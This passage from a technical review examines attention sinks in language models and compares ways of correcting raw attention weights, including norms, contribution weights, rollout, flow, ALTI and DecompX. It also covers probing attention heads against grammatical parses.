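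The causal mask matters more. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while every other position gets a weighted average of several. Kiya and colleagues forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The sink rate at that token rose from below 0.01 to 0.84 in Llama 2 7B and from zero to 0.51 in Qwen2 7B. It rose in all five models, though only from 0.04 to 0.15 in Mistral 7B.

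Peng and colleagues explain how a model could detect an unblended vector. Averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. If all value vectors have length 1 and share a common component of size $c$, the expected squared length of the attention output is

$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ are the attention weights. At the first position the only weight is 1, so the expected squared length is 1. With $c = 0.5$ and even attention over 64 tokens, it is 0.26. Real value vectors are less regular, but the trend is visible in LLaMA 3.1 8B, where the average length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 some 64 tokens later. Feed-forward layers then amplify the difference. By the end of the second layer, the first position has a very long vector that points in almost the same direction for every text.

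This circuit needs no BOS token. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from LLaMA 3.1 8B, the sink rate outside the first two layers stayed at 95%, but in Mistral 7B the overall rate fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which often excluded the first token during training, and call BOS the sole driver of Mistral's sink. Kiya and colleagues produced a small effect in Mistral without BOS, so "sole" is too strong, but their other results also indicate that BOS is the main cause. When they moved BOS to the 16th position, most of Mistral's sink moved with it. The same change gave the Llama models two sinks, one at BOS and one at the beginning.

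Models therefore build sinks in different ways. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that each part of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has a sink. Positional sinks are the more misleading kind for anyone reading attention maps. Qwen and Pythia models put no BOS token before the text, so if a prompt begins with "Paris", most heads can attend to "Paris", and they would do much the same with "However" if the prompt began with that instead.

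### Idle heads and over-mixing

There are several explanations of what sinks do, and some are compatible. The simplest is that an idle head puts its attention on a sink, as in the apostrophe example. Gu and colleagues similarly describe sinks as storing surplus attention that need not contribute to the head's output.

Barbero and colleagues accept the idle setting and ask why so many heads should use it. Each attention layer blends information across positions, and enough blending makes the vectors at different positions too similar to be useful, a problem they call over-mixing. They prove an upper bound on how much a small change in one token can affect another position, treating the attention weights as fixed. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two and adds up the products. Weight that goes to a sink is not available to those paths, so a change in one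 token spreads less.

To check this in Gemma 7B, they changed single words, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the change through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the BOS token. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, since longer texts allow more mixing. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks, and the sink rate generally rose with length until it levelled off.

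The Gemma experiment is hard to interpret because removing the BOS token can break a model. In one small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always first, removing it raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. Changes may spread further in a malfunctioning network for many reasons. The higher sink rates in larger LLaMA models fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler one, that a model with 16,128 heads can have more specialized heads that are idle on any given text. The training experiment is better evidence because it removed nothing from a finished model. It also shows that language modelling does not require sinks, since the short-context models reached a similar loss without them.

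The large loss without BOS also shows a problem with deletion tests. BOS is the same in every prompt, so it cannot explain why the model answered one prompt differently from another. Yet it would rank as the most important token in the input by either a deletion test or attention weight.

### Sinks as reference points

Ruscio and colleagues propose that sinks give the other tokens a fixed reference point, as the origin does on a map. They distinguish three arrangements. LLaMA-type decoders have one dominant reference point at the beginning of the sequence. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker ones, each receiving about 10–15% of the attention. In BERT-type encoders, the reference point shifts from the first token to the last as the layers get deeper.

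Their evidence comes mostly from the shape of the attention maps. They treat each map as a network of links and find, for example, that in LLaMA-type models it resembles a star with the first token at the centre. But any strong sink produces a star, whatever its function. They also report, in slides on the work, that attention maps depart from randomness within the first eight training steps. This shows that structure forms early, but not that it serves as a coordinate system, and Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear only after substantial training.

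Their definition of a sink is also looser than the one behind the sink rate. A token counts as a sink if its weight is in roughly the top 10% of all weights for at least 30–50% of the attending positions. Most weights in a long text are tiny, so a token could qualify with a weight of a few percent. This may be why their method finds several sinks in models where a fixed threshold would find one.

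Engineers use sinks as reference points. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes methods that rank tokens by the angle between their vectors and the sink's, or that use the sink's nearly constant key to speed up computation. These methods work because the sink is stable, but their success doesn't show whether the model itself uses that stability. Testing this would require an experiment that moves the reference point while preserving the idle setting.

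### Sinks that tag other tokens

Some sinks appear later in the text. A head needs only one sink to idle, so idling doesn't explain these well. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) suggests that they label the tokens that attend to them. Every token that gives a sink most of its attention receives nearly the same value vector. These vectors stay in the residual stream, where later layers can use them to tell one group of tokens from another. Zhang and colleagues call this "catch, tag, and release", after the method biologists use to track fish.

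They prove that a two-layer transformer can use such tags to average the numbers that follow a separator. For the input 4, 9, separator, 2, 6, the answer is 4, the average of 2 and 6. In the first layer, 2 and 6 attend almost entirely to the separator and receive its large value vector as a tag. The numbers 4 and 9 come before the separator, so they cannot attend to it and get no tag. In the second layer, the last position attends only to the tagged numbers and averages them. An analyst looking at the first-layer map might well dismiss the attention to a meaningless separator as a sink, but without it the model could not distinguish the numbers to average from the others.

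In Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs formed two clusters according to which sink each token had attended to. The same grouping was still visible in layer 17, though this doesn't show that the later layers use it.

As evidence that the model uses the tags, they compressed it by half with three methods, one of which, OATS, preserves the structure in the weight matrices that creates the sinks. The three compressed models did about equally well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model came to outscore the other two, as one would expect if tags help to keep examples apart. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the sinks. A later version of the paper,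 *Attention Sinks* (2025), adds that the tags contain meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true.

Zhang and colleagues apply their account only to later sinks and think the idle setting may well be right for the first token. Other later sinks may differ from both. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers, some lasting through only part of the network. An attention map does not show whether a sink has a short value vector or a long one that marks every token attending to it. SinkProbe seems to rely mainly on sinks with long value vectors.

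### Shrinking the sink's value vector

Even the first token may do more than keep a head idle. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) examines the direction of the token's value vector as well as its length. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). The first token's vector has a similarity of about −0.2 to the others, so it points slightly against them.

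They then tested whether this small, opposed vector affects the model's predictions. In layers 2 to 30, they multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 1 and 0 and left the attention weights unchanged. They measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token, on 128 educational web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. If the sink were only a place to put spare attention, shrinking a vector that is already close to zero should have made little difference, or even helped.

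Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information. A head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, and because their value vectors point partly in the same direction, the small contributions add up to a drift. The sink's value vector cancels some of that drift. When the researchers set this vector to zero, the weakest head outputs all moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens, as the theory predicts.

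They offer a further argument from the length of a head's output, which they approximate as

$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $s$ the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ the average length of the other value vectors, and $\gamma$ the average dot product between the sink's vector and the others. On the idle account, one might expect the output to be shortest when the sink gets all the attention. They found that it was shortest at a weight clearly below 1, and attribute this to the opposed directions.

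But the formula gives that result even when the sink's vector doesn't oppose the rest. The output is shortest at a sink weight below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is smaller than $s^2$, which includes the case where the sink's vector is at right angles to the rest. With $s = 0.3$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, that weight is 0.92. Changing $\gamma$ to −0.06, which corresponds to a cosine of −0.2, lowers it only to 0.88. The case for suppression therefore rests on the measured directions and the scaling experiment.

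The scaling experiment shows that the first token's value vector has an effect, but cancellation may not be the reason. When the first token is BOS, the causal mask makes this vector identical for every text, so each head adds a fixed vector in proportion to the attention it gives the sink. The later layers were trained with that addition in place, so removing it could harm predictions even if it cancelled nothing. Repeating the scaling with the vector's direction reversed or rotated would help distinguish the two explanations.

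On either explanation, the weight on the sink affects the prediction. It also reflects something about the text, even though the BOS token doesn't, because a higher weight on the sink means the head gave less attention to other tokens. Sinks that tag tokens also determine what later layers can distinguish, which is a second reason not to treat this attention as noise. But claim (b), that high attention shows how much information passes between two positions, fails. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the attention weight alone explained only about 8% of the variation in how much the first token contributed to a layer's output, compared with 45% for later tokens.

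### Models in which a head can abstain

If sinks exist because softmax weights must sum to one, they should shrink when a model has another way to output almost nothing from an attention head. The sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues have one such way, and developers of large models have since adopted others. Kiya and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as recent evidence that reducing sinks is becoming more important.

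Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025. A gate computed from the current token multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so a head can fall silent whatever its attention weights are. Ran-Milo and colleagues list this design among those with little or no sink. The gpt-oss models instead give each head a learned number $b$ that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token:

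$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights on real tokens can then sum to much less than 1, and the remainder goes nowhere.

Removing visible sinks does not by itself improve a model. Peng and colleagues trained models with two methods that help the sink form sooner. One drops the requirement that the BOS position predict the next token, and the other reserves part of the residual stream for the first position. Both methods outperformed a standard transformer and did about as well as gated attention. Having a reliable way to keep a head's contribution small seems to matter much more than whether that mechanism is visible on an attention map.

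However, the choice of design has a large effect on the maps. The table compares the idle head from earlier, in which ten ordinary tokens all score 0, with a head that has a learned term of 5 and one that has a gate of 0.063. The comparison assumes that the sink's value vector is exactly zero.

| Design | Weight on the first token | Weight on each ordinary token | Head's output, relative to a plain average |
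|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a sink | 0.94 | 0.006 | 6% |
| Softmax with a learned term | No sink token | 0.006 | 6% |
| Softmax with a gate | No sink token | 0.1 | 6% |

All three heads write the same thing to the residual stream. The first map suggests strong attention to one token, the second almost no attention to anything, and the third even attention to the whole text. The gated map is the most misleading because it does not show the gate value that silences the head. A weight of 0.1 on a word can therefore represent very different contributions in two models, so comparing their raw weights requires knowing how each model lets a head abstain.

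## Measures that correct attention weights

If we multiply each weight in that comparison by its value vector and any gate, the three idle heads no longer differ. In each head, every ordinary token supplies about 0.006 of its value vector and the sink supplies nothing. Researchers have proposed several similar corrections. Some work within one layer and account for the value vectors, the residual stream and layer normalisation. Others combine results across layers to estimate how much each input token influenced a later position or the final output.

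### Multiplying by the length of the value vector

The simplest correction comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They multiply each attention weight by the length, or norm, of the transformed value vector:

$$\|A_{ij}\,W_O v_j\| = A_{ij}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and their transformed value vectors are (−0.2, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5). The first token resembles a sink, with a large weight and a short vector. Norm-weighted attention comes to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.20, so the ranking changes from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 1. Each of these values is exactly the distance the head's output would move if an experimenter set that token's value vector to zero and left the weights unchanged.

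Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts of about 122 tokens each. The correction would change little if value vectors had similar lengths. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, and in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

The correction changed the separator tokens most. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its value vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. After the correction, separators, full stops and commas generally contributed little, although their raw weights were large. Clark and colleagues had described idle heads attending to separators but had not shown that such attention contributes little.

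BERT's value vectors also reduce the influence of common words such as "the". Rarer words tended to have longer value vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). An attention map therefore does not show this reduction.

These findings describe BERT and don't show whether the norms predict anything. The paper does include one outside test, in which norms matched words between languages more accurately than weights did. But a norm ignores the vector's direction, so two tokens' long vectors can cancel each other out and both tokens will still receive high scores.

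### Taking direction into account

Contribution weights, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone introduced, measure how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the head's output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (A_{ij} W_O v_j)}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\;\frac{\|W_O v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\;\cos(o_i, W_O v_j)$$

The second form shows three factors: the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector, and its alignment with the output. A negative contribution weight means that the token's value vector points against the output. The contribution weights of all tokens sum to 1.

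In the three-token example, the weighted vectors are (−0.18, 0), (0.30, 0) and (0, 0.20). They add up to (0.12, 0.20), which has a squared length of 0.0544. The contribution weights are −0.0216/0.0544, 0.036/0.0544 and 0.040/0.0544, or about −0.40, 0.66 and 0.74. The tokens now rank 3, 2, 1, the reverse of their order by raw weight. The third token moves ahead of the second because the first cancels more than half of the second's vector, so the output points mostly in the third token's direction.

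Dividing by the output's length can make the contribution weights very large when the output is close to zero. If two weighted vectors are (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0), the output is (0.1, 0) and the contribution weights are 10 and −9. This is most likely to happen in idle heads. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that compares each vector with the combined output of all the heads in the layer. There, a head that writes little gets small contribution weights unless the whole layer's output is small.

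They tested this second version on mathematics problems and educational web pages, using four language models (Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B). In each head, they scored every token by its average contribution to later positions, ignoring the sign. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity. They left the sinks in place. They compared contribution weights with raw attention, norm-weighted attention, and norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output.

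They report that contribution weights did best in all four models. Removing the tokens this measure ranked highest did the most damage, and removing those it ranked lowest did the least. Raw attention did worst. Each added factor improved the results, and direction improved them most. On tasks such as MMLU and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 3.1 8B kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when they used contribution weights to choose which tokens to remove.

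The advantage of contribution weights over norms makes sense because the test removes many tokens at once. A norm gives the exact size of the effect of removing one vector, but these sizes don't add up if the vectors point in different directions. Signed contribution weights do add up, so removing a group of tokens whose weights total 0.6 takes away exactly 60% of the output's length in its original direction. The test did not include gradients or any measure that covers more than the attention output, so it does not show that contribution weights are the best measure.

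Cunningham and Muça Cirone's finding that attention explains little of the first token's contribution is also based on contribution weights. The table shows how much of the variation different combinations of factors explain in LLaMA 3.1 8B.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
| Attention weight and relative length | 16% | 58% |
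| Attention weight and alignment | 61% | 83% |
| Relative length and alignment | 73% | 2% |

The table shows how well an attention weight can stand in for a contribution weight, which is the paper's own measure. All three factors together would explain 100% of that measure by definition, whether or not it captured anything about the model's behaviour, so the table is not independent evidence that raw attention misses 55% of what matters about later tokens.

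The same caution applies to their comparison of averages. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the first token received an average attention weight of 0.708 but an average contribution weight of 0.142. They write that adding length to the measure shrinks the first token's share and that adding direction shrinks it further. In their figures for the 1B model, however, adding direction raises the share from 0.147 to 0.243. The rows for the 3B and 8B models are identical, which suggests a copying error.

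### Adding the residual stream and normalisation

Both measures leave out the vector already in the residual stream, which may be much longer than what the heads add to it. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the norm-based measure to cover that vector and the layer normalisation that follows attention in BERT.

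Layer normalisation takes a vector $y$, subtracts the mean $m(y)$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(y)$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry. If $y$ is a sum of vectors $y_j$, then

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Once $s(y)$ is known, everything else is linear, so the output splits exactly into one vector for each input position plus a constant. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from all the other positions and call the sum's length the mixing effect. The length of the vector from the position itself, which includes the residual stream, is the preserving effect. The mixing ratio is the first divided by the sum of the two.

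| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norm-weighted attention | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual stream counted as half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, with the actual residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual stream and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The attention maps suggest that nearly everything at a position comes from other positions, but the full calculation puts that share below a fifth. The value and output matrices in BERT shorten vectors on average, and the largest weights often fall on short vectors. Layer normalisation then reduces the attention output further. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the small contribution from other positions is why overwriting many heads' patterns often does little harm. The share also varied with the token. In the middle and later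 layers, it was 19–30% at the positions of masked words and 15–20% overall.

The 18.8% seems to contradict Brunner and colleagues, who found that a position's own token accounted for only 30.6% of its sensitivity after one layer. Part of the difference may come from the way the two calculations add things up. Suppose that a position's own vector has a length of 81 and the combined vector from its context a length of 19. If the context vector is the sum of 100 equally long vectors at right angles to one another, each must have a length of 1.9. Adding their lengths separately gives 190, and the position's own share drops from 81% to 30%. Brunner and colleagues counted tokens separately, while the mixing ratio lets them cancel. (They also measured sensitivity to small changes, and included the feed-forward layers.)

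So the amount of mixing has no single value, even when the decomposition is exact. The mixing ratio also leaves out the feed-forward layers, and the experiments covered only BERT and RoBERTa models. Recent decoders usually normalise vectors before attention instead of after, and the paper leaves such designs to future work.

### Chaining the layers together

None of these corrections traces a late-layer weight back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both start from the attention map averaged over heads, $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, and give half of each row to the position itself to represent the residual stream. Rollout then multiplies the maps together:

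$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of position $i$ after the last layer comes from input token $j$.

Suppose a two-layer encoder reads three tokens, "baked", "cake" and a full stop. In the first layer, "baked" gives 0.8 of its attention to "cake" and 0.2 to itself, while each of the other two tokens attends only to itself. In the second layer, the full stop gives 0.6 to "baked" and 0.4 to itself, so the second map shows no attention from the full stop to "cake". After the adjustment for the residual stream, "baked" draws 0.4 from "cake" and 0.6 from itself, and the full stop draws 0.3 from "baked" and 0.7 from itself. Rollout therefore attributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the full stop to "cake", 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to "baked", and 0.70 to the full stop itself.

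Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass from each input token to the final position. The route from "cake" has capacities of 0.4 and 0.3, so at most 0.3 can pass. The results for "baked" and the full stop are 0.3 and 0.7. The three results add up to 1.3 because the calculation counts the full capacity of the same pipe for both "cake" and "baked".

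Abnar and Zuidema tested both measures on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared the classification token's row with input gradients and with a "blank-out" test, which replaces one word at a time and records the change in the probability of the right answer. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

| Measure | Blank-out, first layer | Blank-out, last layer | Gradients, first layer | Gradients, last layer |
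|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are clearly better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout in the last, so an analyst of this model could have got most of the benefit by using the first layer's raw attention. The benefit also nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a small pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. Over 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients averaged 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and results varied between sentences by much more than these differences.

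Errors in the attention maps carry over into rollout and flow. Both methods ignore value vectors and feed-forward layers, and both assume an equal split between attention and the residual stream. Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) suggest that this assumption greatly overstates mixing in BERT. If every layer kept 81% of a position's own content, about 8% would remain after 12 layers without ever leaving the position. If every layer kept 51%, as the equal split implies, 0.03% would remain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says that words such as "influence" refer only to the rollout calculation, not to how the model's vectors change.

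Attention sinks make this problem worse in decoders. Suppose every layer gives the first token (BOS) an average weight of 0.708, as in LLaMA 3.1 8B. Rollout's equal split halves this weight, so each layer moves 35% of each position's content to the first token. That content stays there because the first token attends only to itself. After 32 layers, rollout would attribute all but about a millionth of the final position to the first token.

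Abnar and Zuidema warned that the causal mask would bias both rollout and flow towards early tokens, and that decoders would need a correction. *AtMan* (2023) compared an adapted version of rollout on decoders with its own method, which perturbs attention. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, rollout scored 23.1 for average precision in picking out the relevant text, and AtMan's method scored 73.7. The paper did not run flow on large language models because it takes too much computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimated that doubling the length of the text makes flow take 16 times as much computation.

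### Whether flow divides credit fairly

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a payoff among players who produced it together. Each player gets the average of what they add to the payoff over every order in which the players could join, so a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if some tokens receive more attention than others, and they say a similar proof rules out rollout. They argue that flows from tokens in the same layer are Shapley values if the payoff is the total flow.

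Their proof assumes that blocking one token does not affect the flow from another token in the same layer. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, point out that tokens can compete for capacity in later layers. In the two-layer example, "cake" and "baked" can each send 0.3 to the full stop alone, but together they can still send only 0.3, so "cake" adds nothing once "baked" is included. Their Shapley values are 0.15 each, but a maximum-flow algorithm may assign the whole 0.3 to either word. It could therefore give different scores to two words that add the same amount, which a Shapley value never does.

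The objection is right, and the repair that Metzger and colleagues propose helps little. They calculate each token's flow separately and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. The flows are then automatically Shapley values, as the researchers note, but in the example the payoff is 1.3, more than the full stop can receive.

Even a valid proof would show how to divide the flow, not the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, but they say it reflects the model's confidence. Total flow to a single position, such as a classification token, can't reflect confidence. The position's attention weights sum to 1 and the layers below can always carry that amount, so the total is 1 for every input.

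### Rollout with better ingredients

Rollout might work better with a different table for each layer. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, took the exact decomposition that includes the residual stream and layer normalisation, but replaced length with closeness to the output. Let $T_i(x_j)$ be the vector that position $j$ supplies to the layer's output $y_i$. Their method, ALTI, scores it as

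$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1)}$$

$\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues prefer it to ordinary length, which squares the entries, because a few entries in these models are extremely large and would dominate the total when squared. ALTI then multiplies the layers' tables together as rollout does. This requires no assumption about the residual stream, because $T_i(x_i)$ already includes its size.

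Tests of ALTI measured comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better. These are some of the results for BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB.

| Method | SST-2, comprehensiveness | SST-2, sufficiency | IMDB, comprehensiveness | IMDB, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of raw attention | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| Rollout of the 2021 norms | 0.134 | 0.180 | 0.148 | 0.115 |
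| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

The second and fourth rows use the same decomposition and chain the layers in the same way, so nearly all the improvement comes from replacing length with closeness. When Ferrando and colleagues used ordinary distance instead of absolute values, comprehensiveness on SST-2 was still 0.300. Ordinary rollout, the best-known correction, did much worse than gradients.

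They report that ALTI beat integrated gradients on comprehensiveness by 58% on average. Much of that average comes from one dataset of Yelp reviews, where ALTI scored more than twice as high. On the other three datasets, it scored between 18% and 44% higher. ALTI's rankings also agreed better than gradient rankings did across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. This consistency is desirable, but it may come partly from ignoring the classifier. ALTI stops at the last layer, so it gives the same explanation for "positive" as for "negative".

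ALTI has no negative scores either. In the three-token example, the output (0.12, 0.20) has a total absolute value of 0.32, and the three weighted vectors lie at distances of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12 from it. Only the third distance is below 0.32, so the third token gets a score of 1 and the other two get 0, even though the first opposes the output and the second supports it. The example exaggerates the problem because it uses two-entry vectors and no residual stream, but it illustrates Cunningham and Muça Cirone's complaint that distances cannot distinguish help from interference.

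### Following the contribution to the prediction

Rollout has the same limitation as ALTI. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same map whichever class has the highest score. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it cannot separate what supported "dog" from what supported "cat".

Mondal and Jagtap describe a method by Chefer and colleagues from 2021 that brings in the class. It first passes the score for one class back through the network, dividing it among the parts at each step, so that every attention weight receives a relevance $\rho$. It then combines this with the gradient of the class score with respect to the weight:

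$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A^{(\ell,h)} \odot \rho^{(\ell,h)}\right)^{+}$$

The plus sign means that negative entries become zero. The method multiplies these tables across layers, as rollout does. An attention weight counts only if raising it would raise the score for the chosen class, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" can differ. This fits the low violation rates that Liu and colleagues found for attention times gradient.

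As evidence, Mondal and Jagtap reproduce heat maps in which the method isolates the correct animal and rollout highlights both. These maps show that the method's explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. The method also discards negative evidence, and its gradients describe only small changes.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, go further and try to split the prediction itself. Their method divides the vector at every position into one part for each input token and carries the parts separately through all the layers and the classifier. Apart from constant terms,

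$$x_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^{(\ell)}, \qquad f_c = \sum_k f_{c \leftarrow k}$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the part of position $i$'s vector that comes from input token $k$, and $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. Each token ends up with a signed number for each class, so nobody has to summarise a vector by its length or multiply averaged tables. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently outperformed gradient-based and vector-based methods on standard faithfulness tests.

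Feed-forward layers are not linear, so their output has no unique exact split among tokens, unlike the output of an attention layer. DecompX replaces the activation function at each input value with a straight line through zero. Suppose a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and one token contributes 3 and another −4. The output is 0, so the line is flat and neither token gets any credit. Without the second token the output would have been 3, but the split does not show that the second token suppressed it. DecompX also takes the attention weights as given, so a token that matters only because it changes where other positions attend gets no credit.

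### What disagreement between the measures means

The measures often disagree widely. Estimates of mixing in the same BERT model range from 19% to 97%, and rollout and ALTI differ by a factor of four in comprehensiveness on SST-2. The literature doesn't settle which measure is best, because most papers compare a new measure with older ones and report that the new one performs better. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), for instance, reports that its score, Value Zeroing, is superior to other measures of mixing in encoders. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared contribution weights only with raw attention and norms, so their results don't show how the measure compares with ALTI or DecompX.

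Some disagreements reflect an error in one of the measures. Rollout's equal split is a guess about the residual stream, and measurement shows that it is a poor one for BERT. In other cases, the measures answer different questions. The three-token example has no hidden facts, and the rankings still differ:

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
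| Norm-weighted attention | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Contribution weight | −0.40 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ALTI's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in the output if the head cannot attend to the token | 3.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The last row shows how far the output moves when an experimenter blocks a token and softmax redistributes its weight among the rest. Without the first token, the weights on the other two become 0.6 and 0.4, and the output moves from (0.12, 0.20) to (3, 2). By this test the first token matters most by far, and the raw weights give the right order. If the experimenter sets value vectors to zero instead, the norms give the right order. The contribution weights correctly identify the token that accounts for most of the output when nothing is changed.

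This may explain why raw attention did well in one removal test and badly in another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who built AT2 from raw attention weights, removed parts of a prompt by blocking attention to them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead set value vectors to zero, and raw attention came last. The studies also differ in many other ways; for example, AT2 learned how much each head should count. Still, anyone claiming that one measure is more faithful than another needs to specify what "removing a token" means.

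## Searching attention maps for grammar and other known structure

Claim (c) is that an attention pattern shows that the model represents a relation. Corrected measures matter less for this claim because the raw weights already record which positions a head selects. Researchers test the claim by comparing attention maps with structure known from other sources, such as a sentence's grammar or a protein's folded shape. This is a form of probing, which means testing whether one can recover known structure from a model's internal quantities.

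### Scoring a head against a parse

Searches for grammar usually compare attention maps with a dependency parse, in which annotators link each word to the word it depends on, its parent, and label the link. Linguists call the parent a "head", which is unrelated to attention heads. In "She baked a cake", the parent of "cake" is "baked" and the label is direct object. The parent of "a" is "cake" and the label is determiner.

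*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a parser that needs no training. For every word in a set of Wall Street Journal articles, the researchers found the other word that received the most attention and checked whether annotators had marked a grammatical relation between the two. For example, if "cake" attends most to "baked", the head correctly links the direct object to its verb. They scored every head on every relation in both directions, since "baked" could attend to "cake" instead.

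BERT splits about 8% of the words into pieces, so Clark and colleagues first added up the attention weights to each word's pieces and averaged the weights from them. They also ignored attention to the special marker tokens, and they say this made little difference for most heads.

A high score means little alone, because related words often stand in predictable places. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at a set distance. For direct objects, the best offset is two words to the left of the object, which finds the verb in "baked a cake" but not in "baked a chocolate cake".

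| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "a" to "cake" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | "cake" to "baked" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive | "her" to "cake" | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | "in" to "oven" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective | "warm" to "cake" | 75.6% | 68.3% |
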